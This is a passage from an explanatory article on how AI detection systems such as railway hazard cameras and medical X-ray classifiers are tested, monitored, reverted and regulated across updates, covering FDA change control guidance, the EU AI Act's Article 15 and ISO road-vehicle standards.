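Wrong information is harder to notice than missing information. If the station train receives the tunnel's location, it reports 0.5% instead of 33% and doesn't stop, because the threshold for stopping is 1%. Comparing trackside beacons with a count of wheel rotations can expose many location errors, and when the two disagree, the system can use the higher prior. This check fails if both sources are wrong in the same way. It also can't detect a repair crew in the tunnel, because the location is correct and only the assumption that the tunnel is empty is wrong. The system has to receive news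 of the crew's entry another way, such as from the controller's log.

### Replaying images after each change

After every change to the weights, decoder, hardware or threshold, the operator can rerun the replay test on the stored reference images. This catches unexpected changes in output for those images, but not for conditions or hazards missing from the set.

The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents a series of small losses from adding up. Suppose a railway accepts an update to its detection model if the share of people detected falls by no more than 1 percentage point. Five updates could each lose 0.9 points from the previous version and all pass, for a total loss of 4.5 points. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the loss would already be 1.8 points.

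If a change fails the plan's criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, FDA recommends recording it and leaving the change out.

A reference set also becomes less useful as developers learn which images cause trouble and adjust the model to them. The guidance raises this problem for test data that manufacturers reuse. One solution is to hide some images from the developers and regularly replace part of the set.

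FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model, and whether it will tell patients and users about clinically meaningful differences. In the Norwegian mammography study, some interval cancers got the top score only from the new version. If a programme had installed the update before those diagnoses and rerun the old images, some of the women might have been reassessed earlier, but the programme would also have had to deal with many healthy women whose scores had risen.

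### Monitoring and reverting

Monitoring can reveal changes that happen without an update, such as a lens that slowly gets dirty. The railway could track the distribution of scores, the number of needless stops and the share of images without a location. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but none of them directly measures how many people the model misses.

Monitoring data can make a prior worse. Suppose the railway updates the tunnel's prior from the number of people its own system reports. If the low prior causes the system to miss half of the people who enter, the update halves the prior, and the system then misses still more people. The railway can prevent this by using independent records of who enters the tunnel and by having staff review a random sample of images that did not trigger a stop.

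Being able to return to an earlier version limits the harm from a bad update. FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria or a plan for doing so. The operator has to restore the matching threshold and stored statistics as well as the weights. If a threshold of 37 suits the new version and 23 suits the old one, restoring only the old weights leaves the threshold at 37, and the system could miss cases that both complete versions would have caught.

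Reverting to an earlier version doesn't help if the cause is something else, such as a new camera. It also can't undo decisions already made using the faulty version, so the operator needs the records to find which cases to review.

Systems that adapt during use need limits on how they can change themselves. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the range of changes. One boundary could restrict how far the weights move from the original version, though even a small move can change an answer with a narrow margin.

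### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require providers to ensure that high-risk systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This requires consistent levels of performance over time, but does not require two deployments to give the same output. According to *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

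A local threshold is compatible with this wording if the system performs adequately at that site. An unplanned difference could still breach the duty if it made performance inadequate. For example, a system that works well with one make of scanner but poorly with another may breach the duty even if its average accuracy is good.

Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy they used. A single figure for a medical classifier could mislead many clinics if the measure depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. One such measure is the share of flagged X-rays that show pneumonia.

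Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to do this. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Such a feedback loop would arise, for example, if a system learned a tunnel prior from its own detections.

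These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the timetable, and National Law Review gives 27 July 2026 as the date it came into force. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the requirements for high-risk systems now apply in two stages:

- from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act
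- from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment and education as examples of the Annex III uses, and links the 2028 date to section A of Annex I. The 2028 date applies to medical devices. The 2024 Act put trains and cars in section B of Annex I and left them largely to their own sectors' rules, so Article 15 would not apply directly to a train's camera.

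### FDA guidance on planned changes

The FDA's non-binding guidance on change control plans explicitly allows for differences between sites. It recommends that a plan specify whether a change will be the same on every device or will vary, for example between clinics or patients. If the change will vary, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify the difference.

The guidance gives a hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new model only at the sites where it applies. In the labelling, the manufacturer explains how the model accounts for "local experience and prevalence". Two hospitals could therefore get different recommendations for the same patient data under a plan that FDA had authorised. The same reasoning would apply to an X-ray classifier with a local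 prevalence correction, although the software in the example doesn't read images.

FDA also asks whether users can opt out of an update. Opting out protects a clinic that isn't ready for a new version, but clinics with the same product can then keep getting different scores for the same image.

Manufacturers don't have to use a change control plan, which FDA's Jessica Paulsen called "a fully optional mechanism" in a webinar on the guidance (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). Without a plan, a manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

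The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal consequences. FDA says a device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded if its manufacturer departs from the plan, and the agency can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. So a manufacturer that promises in its plan to test every update on a certain set of images has to do so before installing an update under that plan.

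FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) replaced the December 2024 edition in August 2025. It still consists of recommendations, and its stated aim is to support improvements while providing "a reasonable assurance of device safety and effectiveness". *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the new edition also sets out when a change still needs a new submission.

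### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual place. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

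ISO 21448 mainly aims to avoid unreasonable risk, not to make vehicles agree with each other. A manufacturer could use different thresholds in two countries and still meet that aim if the remaining risk was acceptable in both. A manufacturer or railway that wants identical outputs from identical inputs has to write that requirement into its own specification and test for it.
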